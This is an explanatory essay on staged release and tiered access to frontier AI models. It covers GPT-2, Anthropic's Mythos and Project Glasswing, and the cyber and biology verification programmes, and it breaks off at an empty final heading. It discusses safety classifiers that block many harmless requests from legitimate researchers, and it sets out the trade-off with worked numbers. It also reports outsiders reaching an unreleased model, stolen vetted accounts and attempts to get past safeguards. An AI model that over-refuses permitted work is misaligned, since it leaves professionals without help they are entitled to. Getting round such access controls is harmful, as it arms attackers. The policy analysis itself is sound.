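OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It had built four sizes of the model, and published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion, nine months later. Each size went to everyone at once, except that a few research partners got the larger ones early. In the modern form of staged release, a developer instead gives the same model to more people at each stage.

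Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delay gave OpenAI time to study the risks and gave the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read. They monitored online forums and found some people discussing misuse but very few with explicit plans. They conceded that this monitoring could miss governments and skilled criminals. Meanwhile, students in Munich and at Brown University had replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published its version. After that, withholding the largest size could delay only people who couldn't build their own.

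OpenAI also couldn't withdraw GPT-2, because it had published the weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) recommends giving people limited use of a model on the developer's computers instead of a copy of it. The developer can then remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six release options: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. In a staged release, the developer moves through the other options over time. In 2022 Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

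### Reasons for going slowly

One reason to release a model in stages is to learn from limited use before any harm can spread. For this purpose, the first users should resemble the eventual public, including people who are careless or slightly dishonest.

Another reason to release a model in stages is to give defenders time. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain browsers and operating systems can use it to fix those flaws before attackers get a similar model. The public benefits from the fixes without needing access to the model, so the first users should be the people who can fix the most important software, even if they are unrepresentative of users as a whole.

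Releasing a model in stages also lets the developer reverse the release. This works best when the model is hosted and the first users don't yet depend on it, so a hospital that has reorganised its night shifts around a model is a poor choice of first user.

These aims conflict. Fifty software companies and banks can fix a lot, but their use of a model reveals little about how fraudsters would use it.

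### The economics of waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out when it is worth delaying the adoption of a new technology. They imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have switched will then be unable to switch back. The damage is greater when the technology is more capable, because people misuse its capabilities.

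Society learns how dangerous the technology is by waiting, whether or not anyone uses it. In one numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

An industry should switch once the gain from a year's use exceeds the expected loss. With the example's simplifications, the condition is:

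*N* − *O* > *p* × *a* × *s* × [*O*/(*r* − *h*) + (*D* − *N*)/(*r* − *g*)]

*N* and *O* are the industry's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster. The chance that the new technology is disastrous is *p*, the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive is *a*, and the chance of being stuck with the technology is *s*. The expression in brackets is the sum of all the future losses of a stuck industry, where *r* is the rate at which people discount the future and *g* and *h* are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

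At first the two technologies are equally good, so switching gains nothing and risks a permanent loss. As *p* falls and the new technology becomes better than the old one, the least dangerous industries switch first and the others follow at an increasing pace. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, which seems backwards for a better technology. An industry where the damage would be three times its output loses twice its output every year it is stuck. Added up over the future, that loss equals 143 years of current output at the slower growth rate and 1,000 years at the faster one. By the formula, the industry should switch after about 35 years at the slower rate and 48 at the faster one. The loss from waiting is also relatively smaller when growth is fast, because more of the benefit lies in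 the distant future.

The case for slow adoption weakens when its assumptions change. If industries can always switch back to the old technology, each should adopt the new one as soon as it is better. If the damage from a disaster is smaller than the technology's output, society would eventually want the technology even after a disaster, and faster growth then favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption can also be best if rules prevent misuse directly.

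Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using a technology, and that the chance of noticing it equals the share of people who use it. Suppose full release of a model brings benefits of 10 a year, with a 20% chance that it also does harm of 40 a year.

If the developer can undo the release, it should release the model to everyone at once. The first year is worth 2 on average and reveals whether the model is harmful. The developer then continues only if the model is safe, so the second year is worth 8 on average. If the developer can't undo the release, a harmful model keeps causing harm, and full release is worth only 4 over the two years. Releasing it to two-thirds of users first is worth about 4.7. Stages help here only because the release can't be undone, and the best first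 stage is still large.

Hacking has features of both cases. Laboratory tests can reveal a model's skill before anyone else uses it, and defenders can use the delay to fix their systems. But only real use reveals how attackers will try to get past the safeguards. A developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but doing so won't recover patient records already stolen with its help.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning about a technology both by waiting and by using it. They recommend a cap on how far the technology may spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A company that privately knows of a danger can go slower than the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case outcome across the ways a company might learn and the misaligned motives they consider. Their results also hold when waiting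 gives society time to make a dangerous technology safe, assuming that this gets harder as the technology spreads.

Like Guerreiro and colleagues' model, these calculations leave out rival developers, who may release a similar system while the first developer waits.

### The head start for defenders

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use the model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

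Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and many volunteers maintain. Repairs have been much slower in these projects. Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings, so outsiders can follow this part of the work.

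| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Listed or reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 of those 530 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,736 in the ledger | 202 in the ledger; 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |
| Early November | 37,966 | 7,349 in public | 217 in the ledger |

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides the September figures, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) provides the November ones. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

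The 217 repairs amount to 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but that is a harsh measure, because maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them. In September, the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and another 2,096 as reported but not fixed, which gives a repair rate of about 9%, still low. The true number is hard to know because the ledger and the dashboard differ.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the slow start. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some repairs go unannounced, and many maintainers were already overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period can't explain November's total, since many of the reports were older than that by then.

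The findings were also less serious than Anthropic's first ratings suggested. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

These figures probably understate what Glasswing achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own software. These partners may have done most of the useful work, but the public has to trust them and Anthropic about that. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this reliance on trust "a big problem" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*.

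#### Whether the partners needed Mythos

Some of the partners' success may have come from the money. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means writing an attack that uses it. On an index that combines about 15 hacking benchmarks and mostly measures exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

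The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But spending on looking for them had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, only one of the five problems Mythos Preview reported was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this work comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves human time.

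So the restriction probably did more to keep a new skill from attackers than to give defenders one they lacked. Keeping it from attackers is still a good reason to restrict the model, but it seems defenders could have begun much of the repair work earlier with public models and more money.

#### The leak on the first day

A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

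David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person adds up across a group that large. If 5,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%, and with 20,000 people it is 86%. But this leak came through a contractor's systems, so a smaller group of partners might not have prevented it.

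The group still had access two weeks later. Anthropic could have cut off these users at any time if it had known about them, so keeping the model on its own computers helped less than Shevlane's argument suggests.

#### How long the lead lasted

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI judged GPT-5.5 to be about three months ahead of the trend, which would put it roughly four months behind Mythos Preview. By early September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking.

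Anthropic had released a model of the same class to the public even sooner, launching Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Astra both came with safeguards, so the length of the head start depends on which safeguards an attacker can get past. An attacker who could get past Fable 5's had to wait nine weeks, while one who can't get past any developer's may have to wait until a comparable model's weights become public.

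A head start of nine weeks or five months was too short to repair everything. On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five new attacks found with an unreleased research model, including ways to take over Chrome after a single click and Linux with no click. Each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed, so a head start has to be judged by how many dangerous flaws defenders repair in time.

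### What the next stage should depend on

Anthropic said on 2 June that general release would require "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later. It may have finished the safeguards in that week or understated them earlier. But its post hadn't defined "highly robust", so outsiders had no standard to check the decision against.

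A developer could instead publish its conditions before the first stage. For a hosted model with strong hacking skills, they might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Before opening the model to | The developer should show that |
|---|---|
| The next few hundred organisations | Its staff found and cut off a planted intruder within a day, and have reviewed the first group's use |
| All verified businesses | Maintainers have repaired most of the critical flaws reported in the first 60 days, and users have installed the repairs |
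| The public | Outside experts spent 200 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak |

The condition about repairs needs a limit, because maintainers might never clear the whole backlog. Between September and November, Anthropic's count of possible flaws rose by nearly 12,000, while its ledger listed only 15 more repairs.

The value of waiting also depends on when rivals will release similar models. Suppose maintainers repair 100 serious flaws a month, and a rival will release a comparable model with weak safeguards in four months. If the developer waits those four months, maintainers can repair 400 flaws before attackers get such a model. Waiting a fifth month gains very little, because attackers can already use the rival's model.

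Some findings should also lead the developer to reduce access. If it finds an unexplained account in the first stage, it should be able to shrink the group with access until it knows how the account got there.

### Small groups, automatic stages and lost benefits

A small first group may reveal almost nothing about mass use. If one user in 100,000 would cause a serious incident, a stage with 5,000 typical users has only about a 5% chance of including such a person, and vetting users lowers that chance further. Developers can reduce this problem by making later stages larger and more varied, but this exposes more people to whatever the earlier stages missed.

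Early users may also hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the early users, partly to remove that fear.

Stages can also become a formality. Solaiman describes staged release as taking place over a "predetermined amount of time", and a company with a timetable and waiting customers may treat the end of each period as permission to continue. GPT-2 passed every stage, but that doesn't prove the stages were a formality, since OpenAI said that evidence of misuse would affect its timing. However, OpenAI didn't say how much misuse would stop the release.

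Koh and Sanguanmoo warn that a regulator, too, may lose the incentive to enforce a policy once a technology has spread. In their analysis, an adjustable cap avoids this because sticking to it remains the best policy at every point. A real regulator would also face lobbying, which they leave out, so publishing the stopping conditions early is a useful protection.

The most obvious drawback of staged release is that people outside the group have to wait. A small hospital may run the same flawed software as a Glasswing partner but lack the staff to find the flaws. Weaker public models can find and fix some of them in the meantime. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They could work that quickly mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

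The White House opposed enlarging the Mythos group, but in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. At a rate of 150 every eight weeks, reaching even 100,000 would take about a century. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access.

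## Giving different users different capabilities

Anthropic merged Glasswing with its verification programme, which turned an early stage of release into a set of tiers. Two people can now ask the same model the same question on the same day and get different answers, depending on their tier.

A full scheme of tiered access has five parts. The developer verifies the user's identity, and the user states a purpose, such as testing an employer's own network. The developer then gives that user a different version of the model or a looser safeguard setting, monitors what they do with it, and removes them if they misuse it. A scheme that lacks one of these parts is much weaker. For example, the developer can't tell whether users keep to their stated purpose without monitoring them, and a user who has been removed can return under another name if the developer doesn't check identities.

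### One request from three users

Suppose a company makes appointment software for clinics. A programmer there asks a model to find flaws in the company's code, write an attack that proves the worst flaw is real, and run the attack on a live server. A thief who had copied the code could send the same request.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company's models handled the later parts of such a request in May. The example used a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An ordinary account that asked for a working attack got a warning or a refusal, sometimes with an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. A verified professional got the attack code and a vulnerable server to try it on, but was refused when they then asked to run the attack on a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber,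 a version for vetted organisations, built a tool to do that, tried it on a test server and broke in.

For the clinic software, these rules would work out roughly like this:

| Part of the request | Ordinary account | Verified professional | Vetted institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write an attack that proves a flaw is real | No, but the model may offer a safer check | Yes | Yes |
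| Run the attack on a live server | No | No | Yes, if the server's owner has authorised the test |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and didn't intend it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary model. No version could determine who owned the live server, but the vetted institution had identified itself and agreed to test only systems it had permission to test. OpenAI would therefore know whom to hold responsible if the institution broke that promise.

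### Favouring defenders

In cybersecurity, differential access means shaping who gets an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The developer considers both how much damage a criminal could do with a model and which defenders could put it to good use, and may have to help those defenders use it. The developer has three main options.

| Option | When it fits | Defenders | Attackers |
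|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The capability adds little risk | Anyone can use it, and the developer may offer credits or training to the most important | Can use it too, so defenders have to gain more from it |
| Manage access | The risk is moderate | Verified users get it, with stricter checks for stronger capabilities | Must deceive the developer or take over a verified account |
| Deny by default | The capability rivals that of a state's hackers | A few carefully chosen organisations get it | Must steal the model or find an equally good one elsewhere |

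The right option can differ between defenders. A large software supplier may qualify for a model that a town's water company can't have, because the supplier can keep its account secure and its repairs protect thousands of customers. But an attack on the water company could do more harm, and the company may have nobody to fix its systems.

If attackers can download a similar model, denying a water company access leaves it facing AI-assisted attacks without AI-assisted defence. Denying access by default is therefore easiest to justify while the capability is scarce. Even then, at the company's request, the developer or a government could use the model to attack its network and give it a list of flaws. The company would get much of the benefit without having access to the model.

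### Sorting AI systems into tiers

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) start from the AI system and ask who should be able to use it.

| Tier | Capability | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Deliberately limited | Anyone, including anonymous users | Open |
| AI for Exploration, for research and development | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
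| Full-Scale Frontier AI | At or near the frontier | Vetted organisations with approved purposes, whose use the provider records | Not available to the public |

Toh and Jain would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. Each system would go in the highest tier that any rating indicates, so a developer couldn't lower a hacking model's tier by calling it a teaching aid. They want an independent body to assign the tiers because developers that classify their own systems face no outside check.

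Their proposal makes good sense for published weights but is less precise for hosted models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so both would presumably fall into the top tier, and a student could no longer use Fable 5 to revise for a history exam. The commercial schemes restrict particular subjects instead. A Fable user can get full help with accounting or history but much less with attack code. This preserves far more of a general-purpose model's value, but only if the safeguards work.

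### The cybersecurity schemes in use

By 2025, Anthropic was letting some users work without certain classifiers after staff had manually checked each user's legitimacy and security. Anthropic and OpenAI have since turned such exceptions into programmes with published tiers.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now also called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and its Red tier also covers authorised attacks. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. After approval, the safeguards loosen only once someone switches Daybreak on. Organisations in the Red tier need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model.

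OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking and has stricter rules for it. Blue users get the same safeguards as ordinary users, and only Red users get looser ones. On 1 September OpenAI said that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced hacking help first and that Blue users would follow. In November it was still working on extending this help to Blue users, who had to use other models for the work that Astra refused.

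Some users also get a tier below the ordinary one. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company flags as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The overview doesn't explain what gets a user flagged or how to contest the flag. That matters more as models improve, because a wrongly flagged programmer may lose help that competitors still have.

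Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers for security work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
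| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply for a class of model that Anthropic gave to only about 50 organisations in April. The researcher's access would come with safeguards set for defensive work. Every tier still forbids activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

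Looser safeguards may matter more to these users than the choice of model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5, which the public can use, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. If that gap is typical, a professional using Opus without the usual safeguards would get most of the benefit of Mythos.

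### The biology schemes

Biologists have had to wait longer. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. That August announcement introduced a looser classifier, which sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in the company's tests. Patients could ask about their lab results again, but Fable 5 still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules.

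Professionals need help with those same subjects. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked every request about growing pathogens or isolating toxins would block this kind of work as well as attempts to poison people.

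Anthropic created the Life Sciences Verification Program for such users. *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that the first participants had enrolled and would get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. OpenAI runs several similar schemes. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers its main models to vetted organisations that describe their intended use, and *Request access* covers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* notes that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for well-intentioned researchers.

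Vetting is harder in biology than in security. A software company can show that it owns the code it wants to test, but a laboratory has no equivalent way to prove that it will use a virus only to make a vaccine. The developer has to rely on the institution's reputation and biosafety controls. A mistake could also do far more harm, which is a good reason for biology schemes to grow more slowly.

### Why classifiers block harmless requests

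A classifier must allow or block each request, even when it is unclear whether the request is dangerous. If it blocks only clearly dangerous requests, it will miss cleverly worded dangerous ones. Adding a safety margin by blocking borderline requests catches more of these, but it also blocks harmless requests that resemble them.

Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5's hacking safeguards than for any earlier launch, and this blocked the work of many legitimate users. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes "a flood of false positives" in biology.

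Suppose a model receives a million security requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Widening the classifier's margin raises the share of harmful requests it blocks from 90% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones from 1% to 10%. The wider margin stops 90 more harmful requests a day but blocks almost 90,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each additional harmful request it stops.

Now suppose the developer vets professionals, who send 600,000 of the harmless requests and only 10 of the harmful ones. The developer keeps the wide margin for the public and gives the professionals the narrow one.

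| Setting | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmful requests missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin for everyone | 9,990 | 100 |
| Wide margin for everyone | 99,900 | 10 |
| Wide for the public, narrow for vetted users | 45,900 | 11 |

Vetting cuts the false alarms by more than half and lets through about one more harmful request a day. The gain comes from knowing that one group of users contains very few attackers, not from a more accurate classifier.

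Developers can also reduce false alarms by changing what they forbid. Anthropic expected its hacking safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, partly because it let everyone use the new model to find software flaws, which Fable 5 had blocked. A fall in blocked requests is therefore a poor measure of how much a classifier has improved.

### Three premises

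The case for tiers depends on three claims:

1. Dual use: the same help serves defenders and attackers, and the request alone doesn't reveal which of them is asking.
2. Identifiable defenders: the developer can pick out enough of the legitimate users without admitting many attackers.
3. Enforceable tiers: what the developer gives one group stays with that group, and the developer can catch and remove those who abuse it.

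If attackers and defenders made different requests, a good classifier could tell them apart, and users wouldn't need to prove their identity. Anthropic says dual use makes it hard to build hacking safeguards that are both strong and precise. But the two groups' requests overlap more for some tasks than for others. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code but passes requests to scan compiled programs to a weaker model. This distinction is sensible because people who have only the compiled program often didn't write it, but it is rough because anyone can read open-source code.

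If a developer can safely open a task to everyone, it doesn't have to vet, monitor or turn away users for that task. The other two claims face more problems in practice.

### Stolen and shared accounts

In the example above, suppose thieves take over some vetted accounts and send 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests from those accounts. The number that get through would rise from 11 a day to 28. If every attacker had a vetted account, 100 would get through, and the wide margin would provide no protection.

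The damage is much worse if vetted users have no classifier at all, because all 200 requests from the stolen accounts would then succeed, along with 8 from the public. A vetted account should therefore loosen the safeguards without removing them, even though this will sometimes annoy honest professionals. Both companies do this and warn approved users that some legitimate work may still be blocked.

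Their other defences make accounts harder to steal. OpenAI's physical keys protect against fake login pages that collect passwords. Anthropic's digital keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, and from 15 December the company will replace them with a safer login method. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

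Anthropic can enforce these rules with software, but it relies on the organisation's word for others, such as background checks on staff in the Red Team tier. No login method stops an employee with a valid account from misusing the model. On Anthropic's Team plan, every user in the organisation gets the looser safeguards, including people who do no security work. An identity check makes it easier to trace misuse to a person afterwards, which may deter an employee with a career to lose but not a criminal using somebody else's passport.

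### Small organisations that fail vetting

Large security firms can prove what they do with a listing in an industry register. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without such a listing must have been a registered business for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These are reasonable signs of a real business, but they exclude a skilled tester who works alone and two experts who left a large firm less than a year ago to start their own.

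Anthropic can easily confirm that a small hospital is a hospital, but from mid-December even the lowest tier will require login security that the hospital may not have. The hospital needs the help largely because its security is poor, but that is also a good reason to refuse it access, since a thief could easily take over its account.

Strict vetting also reduces the benefit of tiers. If small organisations fail vetting and vetted users send only 200,000 of the harmless requests in the example, the classifier blocks 81,900 harmless requests a day. Vetting then cuts false alarms by only 18%, instead of 54%.

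A hospital may not need an account if someone else can use the model on its behalf. Anthropic lets approved security firms apply to use its models for their customers, who receive a finished report or repaired code and never see the model's raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that the company had also put Mythos 5 inside a product that scans code and suggests repairs, and had set up a $35 million fund of credits, largely for open-source security. These services could reach many more organisations than accounts would, but they still cost money and take staff time, and somebody at the hospital has to install the repairs.

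### Privacy

To remove a user for misuse, the developer has to detect it, which usually requires keeping records of what people ask. Security teams have unusually strong reasons to object to these records. Their requests may describe flaws they haven't repaired yet, so a thief who stole the records could learn how to break into the customers' networks. The identity check also requires a photograph of a passport and perhaps a live selfie, which is a lot to ask of researchers who publish under a pseudonym because they investigate criminals.

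By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Software checks the data for misuse, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. This could work well when the threat is a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them too. It is much weaker when the customer is the abuser, because the abuser's own staff would normally review the evidence.

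The new system wasn't generally available by early December. Until it is, some organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can use Mythos 5.2 with nothing stored. Anthropic can still block their requests as they arrive, but it can't go back and search for a pattern it missed. For these customers, the third premise depends mostly on the identity check and the live classifiers.

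### Users abroad

In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, while it worked with the US government to include others. During the June recall, it could not check users' nationality in real time. A verification programme can check nationality in advance, but nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is a defender.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave more specific reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic considers the laws where it operates and the risk that somebody will divert the model to other uses or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

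Government compulsion is a serious problem for the third premise. A bank might pass every identity check and have excellent security, but its country's intelligence service could order it to share its account. Anthropic would have correctly identified the bank as a defender, yet the intelligence service may also be able to use its access. Seat limits and monitoring help a little, because a sudden change in the bank's requests might reveal the intelligence service's use.

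Refusing the bank does harm elsewhere too. Companies in many countries run the same software, and some of the volunteers who maintain it live in places where the law makes them hard to approve. If one of them can't use the model to confirm a flaw, American hospitals that depend on the software stay vulnerable for longer. Approved firms in other countries could check the code and send the volunteer a fix, which would protect the hospitals without giving anyone else access to the model.

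## Who sets the criteria and chooses the users

A security firm that Anthropic turns down for its Red Team tier can read the published requirements and work out which one it did not meet. In 2026 American officials also began to influence who could use the most capable models, but they published no requirements. People who accept the whole case for limiting access can still object if officials apply the limits in secret, treat companies unequally, or give the decision to an office with a stake in the outcome.

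### The Mythos expansion

Within weeks of announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's use of the model, including the NSA's.

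The fear of misuse was reasonable, because outsiders had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. That is a reason to check each applicant's security, but officials reportedly objected to the whole plan. Their objection would have kept out a bank that logs every session as well as a firm whose staff share passwords.

The worry about computing power is more awkward because the government was a customer as well as the one deciding whether to allow the expansion. Suppose the model can run 1,000 scans a day, of which the NSA uses 300 and each company uses 10. If a contract guaranteed the NSA its 300, Anthropic could serve 70 companies at full speed or all 120 more slowly. Blocking the expansion also protects the NSA's share, but it leaves 200 scans a day unused. The NSA's work may deserve priority in a real shortage, but a contract could have guaranteed that.

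The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. There is no evidence that this dispute prompted the objection to the Mythos plan, and the White House was drafting an order at the same time to let agencies use Anthropic's models. But without written criteria, officials can't easily show that they treated the company fairly. When the June executive order gave agencies a role in choosing trusted partners, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration", as WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) reported.

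In June Anthropic announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations, twice as many as officials had opposed. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the company and the administration were continuing the project. Officials don't appear to have published a reason for changing their minds.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the National Cyber Director, asked the company to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

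On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company had expected to release the model in stages but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI said the arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wide release.

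On the same day, the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again after the recall. It didn't reveal how it had chosen them (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

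Altman's distinction is a good one. If officials doubt a model's safeguards, they have a reason to test it and perhaps delay it, but they need a further reason to let one antivirus company have it two weeks before another. Early access is a commercial advantage, so companies that want it have a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant it.

But developers don't choose neutrally either. OpenAI might prefer its largest customers to a water company that spends little, and it may not know that a foreign intelligence service has broken into one of its proposed partners. Officials who know about the break-in should be able to object to that partner, which they could do without approving the other 19.

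The preview lasted 13 days, during which CAISI tested the model further and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop*.

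The denial is accurate about the executive order, which rules out compulsory clearance, but less convincing about whether OpenAI could safely have refused. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had forced a rival's models off the market, and a company that had watched this might well treat a White House request as an order. OpenAI complied, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. The denial also leaves a company unable to appeal, because officials say they made no decision.

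KEYT reported confusion in the industry about which agency was in charge, because the White House made the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions on Anthropic.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. CNBC's sources said it would also decide which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. According to Quartz (2026), developers would need Washington's sign-off before adding partners to a launch. A White House official answered that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. Both accounts could be true, because officials could approve the list of early users without approving the release.

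### The framework that officials won't publish

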